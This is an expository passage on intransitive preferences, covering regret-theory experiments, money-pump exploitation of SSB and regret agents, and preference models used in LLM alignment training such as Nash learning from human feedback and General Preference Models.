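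The result also depends on the agent comparing acts state by state. A gambler who loses at roulette may just regret not having played craps, and is unlikely to compare his loss with every roll in a craps game he never joined. The 2014 paper models this as regret about the other lottery as a whole, and finds that such an agent can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility. For example, its preferences may satisfy only betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one.

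### Do people choose in cycles?

Regret theory predicts the direction of cycles, so experimenters can distinguish them from random mistakes. In *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) describe three acts that Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden used in a 1991 experiment.

| Act | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
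| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of subjects chose B over A, A over C, and C over B. The theory predicts this direction because the total rejoicing across the three choices is positive. The total is ψ(18,4) − ψ(18,8) − ψ(8,4) in state 1, ψ(8,0) − ψ(8,4) − ψ(4,0) in state 2, and zero in state 3. The first two are positive because one large difference counts for more than its two parts. A regret-averse person can therefore have this cycle but not the reverse one, which would need a negative total. Moderate curves such as u(x) = x^0.8 and Q(z) = z^1.5 are enough to produce the cycle.

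*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) reports that about 20% of the response patterns in the 1991 experiment were cycles, and that more of them ran in the predicted direction than in the reverse. Starmer and Sugden found much the same in 1998.

Event-splitting effects, which Starmer and Sugden had reported in 1993, could also explain the cycle: people tend to give an event more weight when they see it as two smaller events. Suppose the experimenter shows each choice as a table and merges any states between which neither act's payoff changes. In the choice between B and C, the subject sees B's prize of 8 once, with a 60% chance. In the choice between A and B, states 1 and 2 need separate columns because A pays 18 in one and nothing in the other, so the subject sees the 8 twice, with a 30% chance each time. If that makes B more attractive, someone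 who would otherwise rank A first, C second and B last may choose B over A. Since they still choose A over C and C over B, their choices form the cycle that regret theory predicts, even if they feel no regret.

Baillon and colleagues designed their test of transitivity to avoid this problem. Every act had three states, which they never merged or split, and no act paid zero. Earlier experiments had given everyone the same gambles, even though regret theory may predict a cycle for one person and none for another if they value money differently. The researchers therefore measured each subject first and then built the gambles most likely to produce cycles in that person.

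The subjects were 54 students in Rotterdam. Each received €10 and had a 10% chance of playing one of the chosen gambles for real. The experiment had three parts:

1. The researchers looked for an amount x₁ that made the student indifferent between two gambles. One paid x₁ with probability 1/3 and €11 otherwise, and the other paid €20 with probability 1/3 and €16 otherwise. They then replaced the €20 with x₁ to find x₂, and so on up to x₅. Each step makes up for the same disadvantage, so all the steps are equally large for that student. The average amounts were about €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90.
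2. They measured how strongly the student reacted to differences of various sizes. On average, getting €42.70 instead of €20 counted three times as much as getting €33 instead of €20, though the difference in money was less than twice as large. In regret theory, this means that Q is convex.
3. They offered choices among 14 sets of three acts. In one set, with equally likely states, A paid (x₄, x₄, x₂), B paid (x₂, x₅, x₃) and C paid (x₃, x₃, x₄).

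Compared with B, A is two steps better in the first state and one step worse in each of the others. The same pattern appears when B is compared with C and C with A, as in the example with cubes. Any student with a convex Q should therefore choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Very few students chose in the cycle that regret theory predicts. The researchers excluded four students who seemed confused, and 35 of the remaining 50 had a convex Q. Between 6% and 20% of the students chose in a cycle, depending on the set. The average was about 10%, with 4% in the predicted cycle and 6% in the reverse. When the researchers simulated regret-averse subjects who also made mistakes, cycles appeared in more than 25% of cases, and in about half under the more realistic assumptions.

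Mistakes alone could explain the few cycles that did occur. When students faced a choice from the third part a second time, they gave the same answer only 73% of the time. If a student has transitive preferences and errs on each choice independently with probability e, the chance of two different answers to the same question is 2e(1−e), and the chance of a cycle in a set of three choices is half that, e(1−e). An inconsistency rate of 27% would therefore produce cycles about 13.5% of the time, which is more often than they occurred.

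The students most likely to have cycles showed some sign of the predicted effect. Those with a more convex Q chose in the predicted cycle more often, and those with a more concave Q chose in the reverse cycle more often. But none of these students produced more than three cycles in 14 sets.

The students did not maximize expected utility either. Prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted their choices better than regret theory, though it also failed a strict test. In prospect theory, the weight of a prize depends on how it ranks among the others in the same gamble, and people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This weighting may explain the convex Q in the second part. The students may instead have used simpler rules in the third part, where the gambles had three prizes instead of two. Baillon and colleagues do not deny that regret affects choices,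 but they found no reason to give up transitivity in describing them.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) conjecture that cycles may be rarer still when more is at stake than in experiments, which usually involve less than $50. They suggest that people may ignore the difference between 8 and 4, and between 4 and 0, but notice the difference between 8 and 0. That is less plausible for 8,000, 4,000 and 0. The conjecture doesn't fit the original form of regret theory, in which one cycle implies others everywhere. For example, adding a very likely state in which all three acts pay the same doesn't affect any comparison, so the cycle survives among acts that are now almost identical. Bikhchandani and Segal therefore construct a version in which the agent does not simply add up its regrets, and has cycles only among similar acts.

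### Is it rational to avoid regret?

Cycles are rare in experiments and the Allais preferences are common, but neither fact shows whether the preferences are rational. Loomes and Sugden offered their theory as an account of rational choice as well as of behaviour. They argued that many people feel regret and rejoicing, and that someone who expects these feelings makes no mistake by taking them into account. Even if her preferences are cyclic, she has reasoned correctly about what each choice will be like for her. Bell also thought that including regret might improve the theory as a guide to what people should do.

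In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993), Sugden derived a form of the theory from axioms close to Savage's but without transitivity. He extended it to larger menus by letting the preference between two acts depend on which other acts are available.

The example with cubes shows what such an agent will give up. Take 0.3 away from every payoff of A, so that it pays 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7. Compared with B, it now pays 1.3 less in two states and 1.7 more in the third. The cubes add up to

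−2.197 − 2.197 + 4.913 = 0.519,

so the agent still prefers A. It has turned down an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3 for an equal chance of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7. This isn't a sure loss, because A still pays more than B in the third state, and whether anyone could exploit the agent depends on how it handles a series of offers. But anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities should consider it a mistake.

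Loomes and Sugden can reply that the agent also cares about what it missed. Getting 1 when it could have had 3 is then a worse outcome than getting 1 when it could have had 2. This removes the cycle, as in Broome's mountaineering example. But regret theory remains testable because u and Q determine how much each missed prize matters. Baillon and colleagues could measure both and predict specific choices.

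This defence applies only to agents that have such feelings and expect to learn what they missed. If B's result will stay secret, a person who chooses A has much less regret to fear. An agent that feels no regret needs some other reason to give large differences extra weight. The philosophy article *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) proposes one based on the comparison itself. It argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the value of a difference need not be proportional to its size. This argument does not rely on feelings, but it faces the same objection as Fishburn's example of the pay rises.

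## Whether agents with these non-transitive preferences can be exploited

Some defenders of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility think the maximal lottery is enough to answer the money pump argument. A good test of this claim is the budget agent, which prefers proposal A to B by 40, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10.

To put a price on the agent's choices, φ has to cover money as well as proposals. Let X − s mean that the agent gets X and has paid s, and suppose that each unit of money counts for one unit of φ:

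φ(X − s, Y − t) = φ(X,Y) + t − s.

The agent will then pay anything below 10 to replace A with C, below 10 to replace C with B, and below 40 to replace B with A.

### Selling one swap at a time

Suppose the agent holds A and chooses myopically. An exploiter sells it C for 9, then B for another 9, then A for 39. The agent has A again and is 57 poorer. The exploiter could charge up to just under φ(A,B) + φ(B,C) + φ(C,A) = 60 for one full loop. That sum is zero for every expected utility maximizer, so in this setting the possible loss per loop measures how far the agent is from having a utility function.

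A sophisticated agent would not complete the loop, but the upfront pump still exploits it. Suppose the agent holds C, and the exploiter will offer it free swaps, first for A and then for B, unless it pays him 9 not to. The agent foresees that it would end up with A, and it prefers C − 9 to A by 1, so it pays.

Tossing a coin at each offer doesn't help, because a mixture of the two prospects is worse than the better one.

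### Offering the whole menu

Brandl and Brandt reply that the money pump works only because the exploiter splits up the menu. If A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, their mixtures fill the rest of it. Each offer involves two corners, or at most the edge between them. The maximal lottery, 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, lies in the interior, so the agent can never choose it. If the agent could choose from the whole triangle, it would take that lottery and refuse any later offer of A, B or C. This holds as long as the exploiter charges for swaps, because the lottery scores exactly zero against every other mixture and so beats B − 1 by 1.

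Fishburn agreed that it is irrational to be a money pump. But he thought the money-pump story involved strategy and deception beyond the basic problem of choice, and he found it hard to imagine a sensible person playing along once she understood the game. The upfront pump is a reply to this objection, because its agent knows every offer in advance and still pays.

Fishburn (1991) also objects, in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". Brandl and Brandt, who quote the remark, take the transitive thinking to be about money. The objection has some force against the idea that the pump moves an agent steadily down a scale of preference, because the budget agent's preferences form a cycle that includes the pump's final result, A − 57. The agent prefers A to A − 57, A − 57 to B − 18, B − 18 to C − 9, and C − 9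 to A.

A − 57 is still a bad result under SSB theory. A scores 57 more than A − 57 against every alternative, so no maximal lottery gives A − 57 any probability when A is available. The agent can therefore count the payment as a loss by its own preferences, without appealing to a transitive standard.

### Restarting the pump

The lottery protects the agent only until the draw. With probability 2/3 the draw gives C, and the agent will then pay 9 to swap it for B. After that, the exploiter can sell it A for 39 and C for 9. The same loop works if the draw gives A or B, so a myopic agent loses 57 whatever the outcome.

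A sophisticated agent can lose money before the draw. Suppose the exploiter will offer one swap afterwards: C for 9 if the draw gives A, A for 39 if it gives B, or B for 9 if it gives C. The agent knows that it would accept, and that it would pay

1/6 × 9 + 1/6 × 39 + 2/3 × 9 = 14

on average. The swaps change the probabilities to 1/6 A, 2/3 B and 1/6 C, but that is no consolation, because the agent is indifferent between the maximal lottery and any other mixture. It will therefore pay up to 14 in advance to be left alone with a lottery it already has.

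An exploiter can also trade with the agent both before and after a lottery is drawn. The forum post *Money pumping* distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly its starting position with no lottery drawn in the meantime, so the exploiter can repeat it immediately. A weak pump leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, but a lottery may be drawn along the way, so the exploiter can collect only once per draw. The post shows that any agent that violates independence is open to a weak pump if it considers only the current offer. The exploiter gets the agent to sign a binding contract before the draw, then sells it a release from the contract afterwards.

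A contract could exploit an agent that chooses the maximal lottery by giving it B if the draw gives A, C if it gives B, and A if it gives C. Each replacement is worse for the agent than what it drew. But before the draw, the contract only changes one mixture into another, and the agent is indifferent between them, so it signs for a bonus of 1. After the draw, it pays 39, 9 or 9, depending on the outcome, to undo the replacement. It ends up with what the draw would have given it anyway, after a net loss of at least 8.

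This version of the exploitation fails on Fishburn's view of the theory. He was comfortable judging prospects by their probabilities alone only if the events that determine their outcomes are causally independent. Here the same draw determines both what the contract pays and what the agent would have had without it. An agent that compared the two for each possible draw would see that signing always leaves it worse off, so it would not sign.

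An agent that holds the maximal lottery is also open to a strong pump, even if the lottery is never drawn. Since the agent is indifferent between the lottery and B, a bonus of 1 is enough to make it take B. The exploiter then sells it A for 39 and pays it another 1 to trade A for the lottery.

| Step | Agent now has | Score against what it had before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lottery | |
| Takes B and a bonus of 1 | B + 1 | 1 |
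| Buys A for 39 | A − 38 | 1 |
| Takes the lottery and a bonus of 1 | lottery − 37 | 1 |

Brandl and Brandt's reply therefore shows only that an agent cannot be exploited if it chooses once from the whole menu and receives no further offers. If it does receive a series of later offers, it is about as vulnerable as it was without the lottery.

### What stops it, and at what price

One remedy is for the delegates to pass a law that requires the treasury to fund whichever proposal the draw selects and forbids anyone from reopening the question. This works if the law takes effect before any exploiter can make an offer. But it also prevents the agent from correcting a real mistake, such as an arithmetical error found in proposal C after the draw. The law also has to be cheap. An agent that expects to pay 14 on average after the draw would pay nearly that much for a binding law, so an exploiter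 who controls access to the law can collect the money that way instead. Funding the three proposals in proportion avoids the draw, but it does not stop the strong pump with bonuses.

A resolute agent can avoid exploitation without a law by adopting the rule of never paying to exchange one of the three proposals for another, and keeping to it. Judged by its preferences before the draw, the agent loses nothing by following this rule, because whichever free swaps it later accepts or refuses, it ends up with some mixture of A, B and C, and it is indifferent between all of those mixtures and the maximal lottery. The rule also lets it keep the exploiter's bonuses.

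The drawback is that an agent that has drawn B must turn down A at a price of 39, even though it would gladly pay that at the time. Gustafsson thinks refusing would be irrational. For an agent that can store and follow a rule, the practical difficulty is recognizing when a trade includes a payment. An exploiter could offer a version of proposal B with 9 units quietly cut from the schools budget and call the swap free.

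The agent could also insist on mixing again. If it can choose any mixture of A, B and C for free at every step, it will never pay for a swap, because the maximal lottery beats every option that costs money. This remedy requires no promise and no resistance to temptation. But whichever proposal is drawn, the agent prefers another, so it has a reason to draw again, and the budget may never pass. If there is a deadline, the last draw has to stand, and an exploiter who can make one more offer after it gets his 9 or his 39. The agent can therefore rely on mixing again only if someone else keeps the free mixtures available until after the exploiter has left.

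### The regret agent

The regret agent that cubes differences in payoff has the same preference cycle among three acts. Across three equally likely states, A yields (1, 2, 3), B yields (2, 3, 1) and C yields (3, 1, 2).

The agent will pay up to about 0.33 for each swap. If it starts with A and decides each offer alone, an exploiter can sell it C, B and A in turn for 0.3 each before anyone learns the state. The agent then has A − 0.9, which pays 0.9 less than A in every state. After seven swaps it has paid 2.1, which is more than any of the acts pays on average. A utility maximizer that cares only about money would not pay for the first swap, because the three acts are the same lottery. The upfront pump also works, because the agent prefers A − 0.3 to B. An even mixture of the three acts is a maximal lottery for this agent, but once the draw gives it one of the acts, it can be exploited in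 the same way.

*Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) proposes a version of the theory for choices among more than two acts. It shows that an agent who follows this version does not cycle endlessly and that nobody can pump it into bankruptcy, even if its preferences between pairs of acts are non-transitive.

Looking beyond the current pair can help the agent. Suppose it compares each possible result of the series with every other and adds up the rejoicing and regret. Keeping A scores −0.173 against C − 0.3, 5.816 against B − 0.6, and 0.729 against A − 0.9.

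| Swaps bought | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 6.37 |
| 1 | C − 0.3 | 5.82 |
| 2 | B − 0.6 | −5.82 |
| 3 | A − 0.9 | −6.37 |

The agent keeps A and pays nothing. Each result now has a single number, so for this series of offers the agent behaves like a utility maximizer. The numbers would be different for another series.

A regret agent has a good reason to choose like this, because when the state becomes known, it learns what every act it turned down would have yielded. It is hard to see why it should regret missing the last offer but not the first. Anyone who holds that only the options still available should matter must reject most of this regret. The budget agent has no similar reason to consider past options, because φ covers only proposals and money.

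The protection depends on knowing the offers in advance. If the exploiter reveals them one at a time, the agent pays 0.3 for C, because it then knows only of A and C. When the exploiter offers B, the agent compares B − 0.6 with both A and C − 0.3 and refuses, so it pays only once.

The exploiter can get the agent to resume trading by offering decoys. Suppose he offers an act that pays nothing in states 1 and 3 and loses 5 in state 2. The agent declines, but this act is now among the options it is glad to have avoided. B pays 3 in state 2 and C pays only 1, and cubing exaggerates the gap, so B becomes the more satisfying choice and the agent buys it. A second decoy, which loses 6 in state 3, gets the agent to buy A, so it ends up with the act it started with and is 0.9 poorer.

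### What the exploiter has to know and control

The exploiter does not need to know φ. He can offer each swap in both directions, see which ones the agent accepts, and raise the price until it refuses. Refused offers cost him nothing. The strong pump with bonuses is riskier, because he pays 1 before he earns anything, and a resolute agent will keep the money. But he gains 37 if the agent is myopic, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of that is more than 1 in 38.

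Controlling the menu is harder. The exploiter has to be able to deliver all three options and keep the agent away from anyone who would let it choose freely among them. A rival could also sell the same swaps for less. In the discussion of *Money pumping*, one commenter calls the whole subject arbitrage and points out that traders who use such opportunities make them disappear. Trading does close a gap between two market prices, but it doesn't remove a cycle in an agent's preferences. Competition would lower the price of each swap, but a myopic agent would go on buying until it ran out of money or changed its preferences.

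### Is the loss a failure by the agent's own standards?

In the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings*, one participant describes an agent that likes a history in which it cycles from A to B to C forever and pays for every lap. Its payments are not a loss, because it gets something it values in return, like someone paying for a fairground ride. The budget agent is different because it gets nothing it values from cycling and prefers A to A − 57.

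It is less clear that the agent has made a mistake. In *Rational Choice*, Sugden (1991) sets out David Hume's view that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the agent chooses means that do not serve its end. On this view, anyone who calls non-transitive preferences irrational has to show that they rest on inconsistent beliefs.

The myopic agent is easy to fault by this test because it buys C without realizing that it will end up with A − 57. The sophisticated agent that pays 9 to keep C has no false beliefs. At the first offer it makes the best choice it can, given what it would do later, and at each later offer it would take what it prefers. Its choices serve it badly only as a series, since it would have kept C for free by refusing every offer. A follower of Hume can call this a failure of means only by treating the agent as a single planner over the whole series,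 and such a planner could have been resolute and paid nothing.

Avoiding the loss does not show that an agent's preferences are rational either. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) recalls the old objection that an agent can escape exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational in its preferences. He argues that a newer, synchronic version of the pump faces parallel objections. The old objection applies to the resolute budget agent. If its cyclic preferences are irrational, they remain so even when it avoids exploitation.

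### Which agents can be exploited

In the table, "full menu" means that every mixture of the three options is available for free. The last column assumes that the final draw comes after the exploiter's last offer. The resolute agents may still pay for a swap, but they never pay for something they could have kept for free.

| Theory and mode of choice | Pairwise swaps only | Full menu once, no later offers | Full menu once, then more swaps | Full menu at every step |
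|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB, myopic | exploitable | not exploitable | exploitable | not exploitable |
| SSB, sophisticated | exploitable | not exploitable | exploitable | not exploitable |
| SSB, resolute | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable |
| Regret over the current pair, myopic | exploitable | not exploitable | exploitable | not exploitable |
| Regret over the current pair, sophisticated | exploitable | not exploitable | exploitable | not exploitable |
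| Regret over the current pair, resolute | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable |
| Regret over all offers, known in advance | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable |
| Regret over the offers so far | exploitable with decoys | not exploitable | exploitable with decoys | not exploitable |

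## How AI systems are trained on general preferences

Language models learn what to write partly from people's choices between pairs of responses. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed training methods that allow these choices to form cycles. In its pure form, the best-known method is designed to find a maximal lottery over responses. It uses the preferences of the people who judge the responses, which the trained system need not share.

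### One score per response

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers give a language model a prompt, collect two responses and ask an annotator to pick the better one. After many thousands of such choices, they fit a Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), known as its reward, and derives the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ from the difference in scores:

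P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way.

The developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores. Researchers call the model a policy, written π, because for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

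average r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Developers include this penalty because the scores are reliable only for responses similar to those the annotators judged.

For any one prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses and r is a utility function, which rules out cyclic preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′, log(P/(1−P)), equal r(y) − r(y′), so the log-odds around any loop of three responses add up to zero, as in Fishburn's test for expected utility.

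Majority votes can fail this test even if every voter is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log-odds are about 0.69 for each pair and add up to 2.08. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

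A weaker requirement is that the scores put the majority's favourite ahead in each pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking every group of three options is enough to rule out cycles. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle.

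Bradley–Terry can also pick the wrong response when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But all five annotators prefer A to B, so A gets seven votes across its two comparisons and C gets six. The fitted model therefore scores A highest, and a policy trained for long enough on that score always answers A.

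### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the scores with a preference model, a neural network that takes two responses, y and y′, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only constraint is that P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to 1, so the modeled preferences can be cyclic.

Training then becomes a game between two policies. Both respond to the same prompt, and P(π over π′) is the average chance that people prefer the response from π. The Nash policy is the one with the best worst-case result:

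π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum of P(π over π′) over all rivals π′.

Since both players choose from the same policies, neither has an advantage, and the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

Munos and colleagues argue that this suits a divided population. Suppose there are three types of people. The first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, the third prefers C to B, and each chooses at random between the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a fully trained policy gives only A. If the shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, it gives only B. The Nash policy barely changes, from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. That is attractive for questions of taste or opinion, but someone who asks for a fact gains little from an answer picked at random from three.

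### The Nash policy as a maximal lottery

To see the link with skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, let

φ(π, π′) = P(π over π′) − ½.

The two players' win rates add up to 1, so swapping the policies changes only the sign of φ. If a policy acts like π₁ with probability λ and like π₂ otherwise, its win rate is the corresponding weighted average of theirs, so φ is linear in each policy. Together, these properties make φ an SSB function. The Nash policy satisfies φ(π*, π′) ≥ 0 for every rival π′, so it is by definition a maximal lottery.

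If the 100 budget delegates were annotators and A, B and C were responses, φ would be 0.2 for A over B and 0.05 for each of the other two steps of the cycle. These values are in the same proportions as the earlier 40, 10 and 10, so the Nash policy would give C with probability 2/3, and A and B with probability 1/6 each.

The Nash policy doesn't always mix responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, it gives a single response exactly when that response beats every other by majority. This can happen even if the other responses form a cycle. When no such response exists, the policy mixes at least three. So if 51% of people prefer one response over each alternative, the policy never gives the others, which limits how well the method protects minority views.

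Some methods use log-odds as the payoff instead of win rates. Log-odds averaged over both policies' responses are also skew-symmetric and bilinear, so the equilibrium is again a maximal lottery, but for a different φ. For the budget responses, using log-odds raises C's share only slightly, from 66.7% to 67.9%. If 99% of people preferred A to B, however, it would raise C's share from 83% to 92%.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds payoff equals the difference in reward, so the game leads back to standard RLHF. Win rates can still rank policies differently from average reward. Suppose a poor, a decent and a brilliant response have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that gives the brilliant response 20% of the time and the poor one otherwise has an average reward of 2. A policy that always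 gives the decent response has an average reward of 1, but it wins 58.5% of comparisons against the first policy. Without restrictions, the best policy by either measure always gives the brilliant response, so the difference matters only when something restricts which policies are possible.

Shi and colleagues also show which payoffs guarantee that the equilibrium selects a response that beats all others. The payoff for a majority only has to be at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a minority lower than for a tie. The preference model can therefore misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to that response, as long as it correctly identifies which response in each pair the majority prefers. But Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can guarantee a policy that matches people's preferences in proportion, even if Bradley–Terry holds. Such a policy would, for example,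 give a response 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it to the only alternative.

The closeness penalty changes the game more than the choice between win rates and log-odds does. Munos and colleagues define

P_τ(π over π′) = P(π over π′) − τ × KL(π, π_ref) + τ × KL(π′, π_ref).

Swapping the players still turns a value of P_τ into 1 minus that value, and the game now has exactly one equilibrium. But the KL terms are not linear in the policies, so this equilibrium is generally not a maximal lottery. In the budget example, if τ is 0.1 and the reference model gives all three responses equally often, the equilibrium is about 42% A, 18.5% B and 39.5% C. A has replaced C as the most common response, and a rival that always answers A beats it 51.7% of the time. Developers rarely train without some restraint of this kind, so their models only approximate maximal lotteries.

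### Training by self-play

Nobody can solve this game directly for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium in small steps, training the policy at each step to beat a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that, in an idealized setting, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. Many older algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large model.

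Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarizing text, with a larger language model as the judge. One version beat a standard RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Another version, trained only to beat the starting model, did so 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 14.8% of the time. Learning to beat one fixed opponent evidently did not carry over to others. The researchers caution against using the experiment to rank the two approaches. Their method relies on a preference model and RLHF relies on a reward model, so a fair comparison would also have to consider how good each model is.

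In 2024, Yue Wu and colleagues proposed self-play preference optimization (SPPO), in which the policy competes against itself. In each round it writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then moves the policy towards

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × win rate),

where η controls the size of the step.

With the budget responses and equal starting probabilities, A wins 55% of the time, C 50% and B 45%, so A becomes more common. That helps C, which beats A, and as C spreads, B benefits. The policy can therefore circle around the equilibrium without settling. The average policy over T rounds does approach the equilibrium. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Later experiments with SPPO typically ran three rounds and tested the policy from each one, so they provide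 little evidence of how close a trained model comes to the Nash policy.

### Representing cycles with vectors

A preference model that reads responses in pairs is slow, since ranking K responses takes on the order of K² comparisons. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, avoids both problems. It reads each response once and assigns it a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, a and b, and the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ are

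s(y, y′) = ab′ − a′b.

If b is always 1, the score is a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If b varies but stays positive, the formula has the same form as weighted linear utility and still allows no cycles. Cycles become possible when b can be negative. For example, if each response is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from y to y′. Each response therefore beats any other that is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three responses spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle.

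Longer lists consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up their scores. With enough pairs, it can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores, including the budget agent's.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI-generated ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from pair to pair. For example, one response might beat a second on honesty, and the second might beat a third on helpfulness. The datasets had between 216 and 363 instances each. The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in every dataset, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

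The gap was inevitable because any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so no Bradley–Terry model could have scored above 66.7% on complete cycles. The models were also trained and tested on different pairs from the same small datasets. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles that researchers have put into the data, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain them.

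Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to identify the better of two responses. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the General Preference Model scored 82.29% and Bradley–Terry 74.85%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.90% and 90.56%.

These preference models gave mixed results when used to train a language model. After three rounds with the smaller preference models and a log-odds payoff, the language model trained on general preferences won 48.25% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the one trained on Bradley–Terry scores won 44.20%. But the general-preference version's responses were about 20% longer, and AI judges tend to rate longer responses higher. After a correction for length, the Bradley–Terry version had the higher win rate, at 42.21% compared with 37.74%.

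### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most preferences between responses probably reflect a ranking, even if some form cycles. Nearly everyone prefers a correct proof to a wrong one, whatever they think about style. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore give each response a Bradley–Terry score as well as a vector, and add the two parts:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′),

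where c is a General Preference Model. The design follows a theorem from game theory. For a given set of responses, any skew-symmetric score splits in exactly one way into a ranked part and a cyclic part that averages zero for every response.

In the budget example, A averages (0 + 40 − 10)/3 = 10 against the three proposals, counting its score against itself as zero. B averages −10 and C averages 0. The differences between these averages form the ranked part, and subtracting them from the original scores leaves the cyclic part.

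| Comparison | Score | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B over C | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| C over A | 10 | −10 | 20 |

The ranked part adds up to zero around the loop, so the whole 60 that an exploiter could charge the budget agent for one loop comes from the cyclic part.

Huang and colleagues criticize the General Preference Model for tangling the two parts together. With only two numbers per response, the model cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. This is because the vectors in a cycle must surround the centre of the circle, but a response can beat only those in the half-circle ahead of it. Longer vectors can represent this pattern, though Huang and colleagues argue that some cycles still rule out an overall winner. Their proof assumes one particular arrangement of the vectors. The same cycle can be arranged differently,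 with a spare pair of numbers for the winner, so the objection is stronger against very short vectors than against the model in general.

One test used data built from UltraFeedback, in which preferences among three responses formed a cycle and a fourth response beat all three. The General Preference Model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle. The hybrid model learned to recognize the winning response more quickly than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response, and it ended with higher accuracy.

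The differences were much smaller on ordinary preference data. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's best version. RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark in which the model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

| Benchmark and source | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | |
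| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

Zhang and colleagues found an advantage of 7.44 points for the smaller model. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the advantage fell to 1.23 points, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model did better. Huang and colleagues also tried only vectors shorter than those that had given the best result before.

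Huang and colleagues vary the weights of the two parts when training language models. In round t, they multiply the ranked part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and in the third and last round the ranked part still has almost four times its weight. With the larger preference model, this schedule gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.90%. Equal weights throughout gave 40.62%, almost the same as the 40.56% from plain Bradley–Terry, though equal weights helped more with the smaller preference model.

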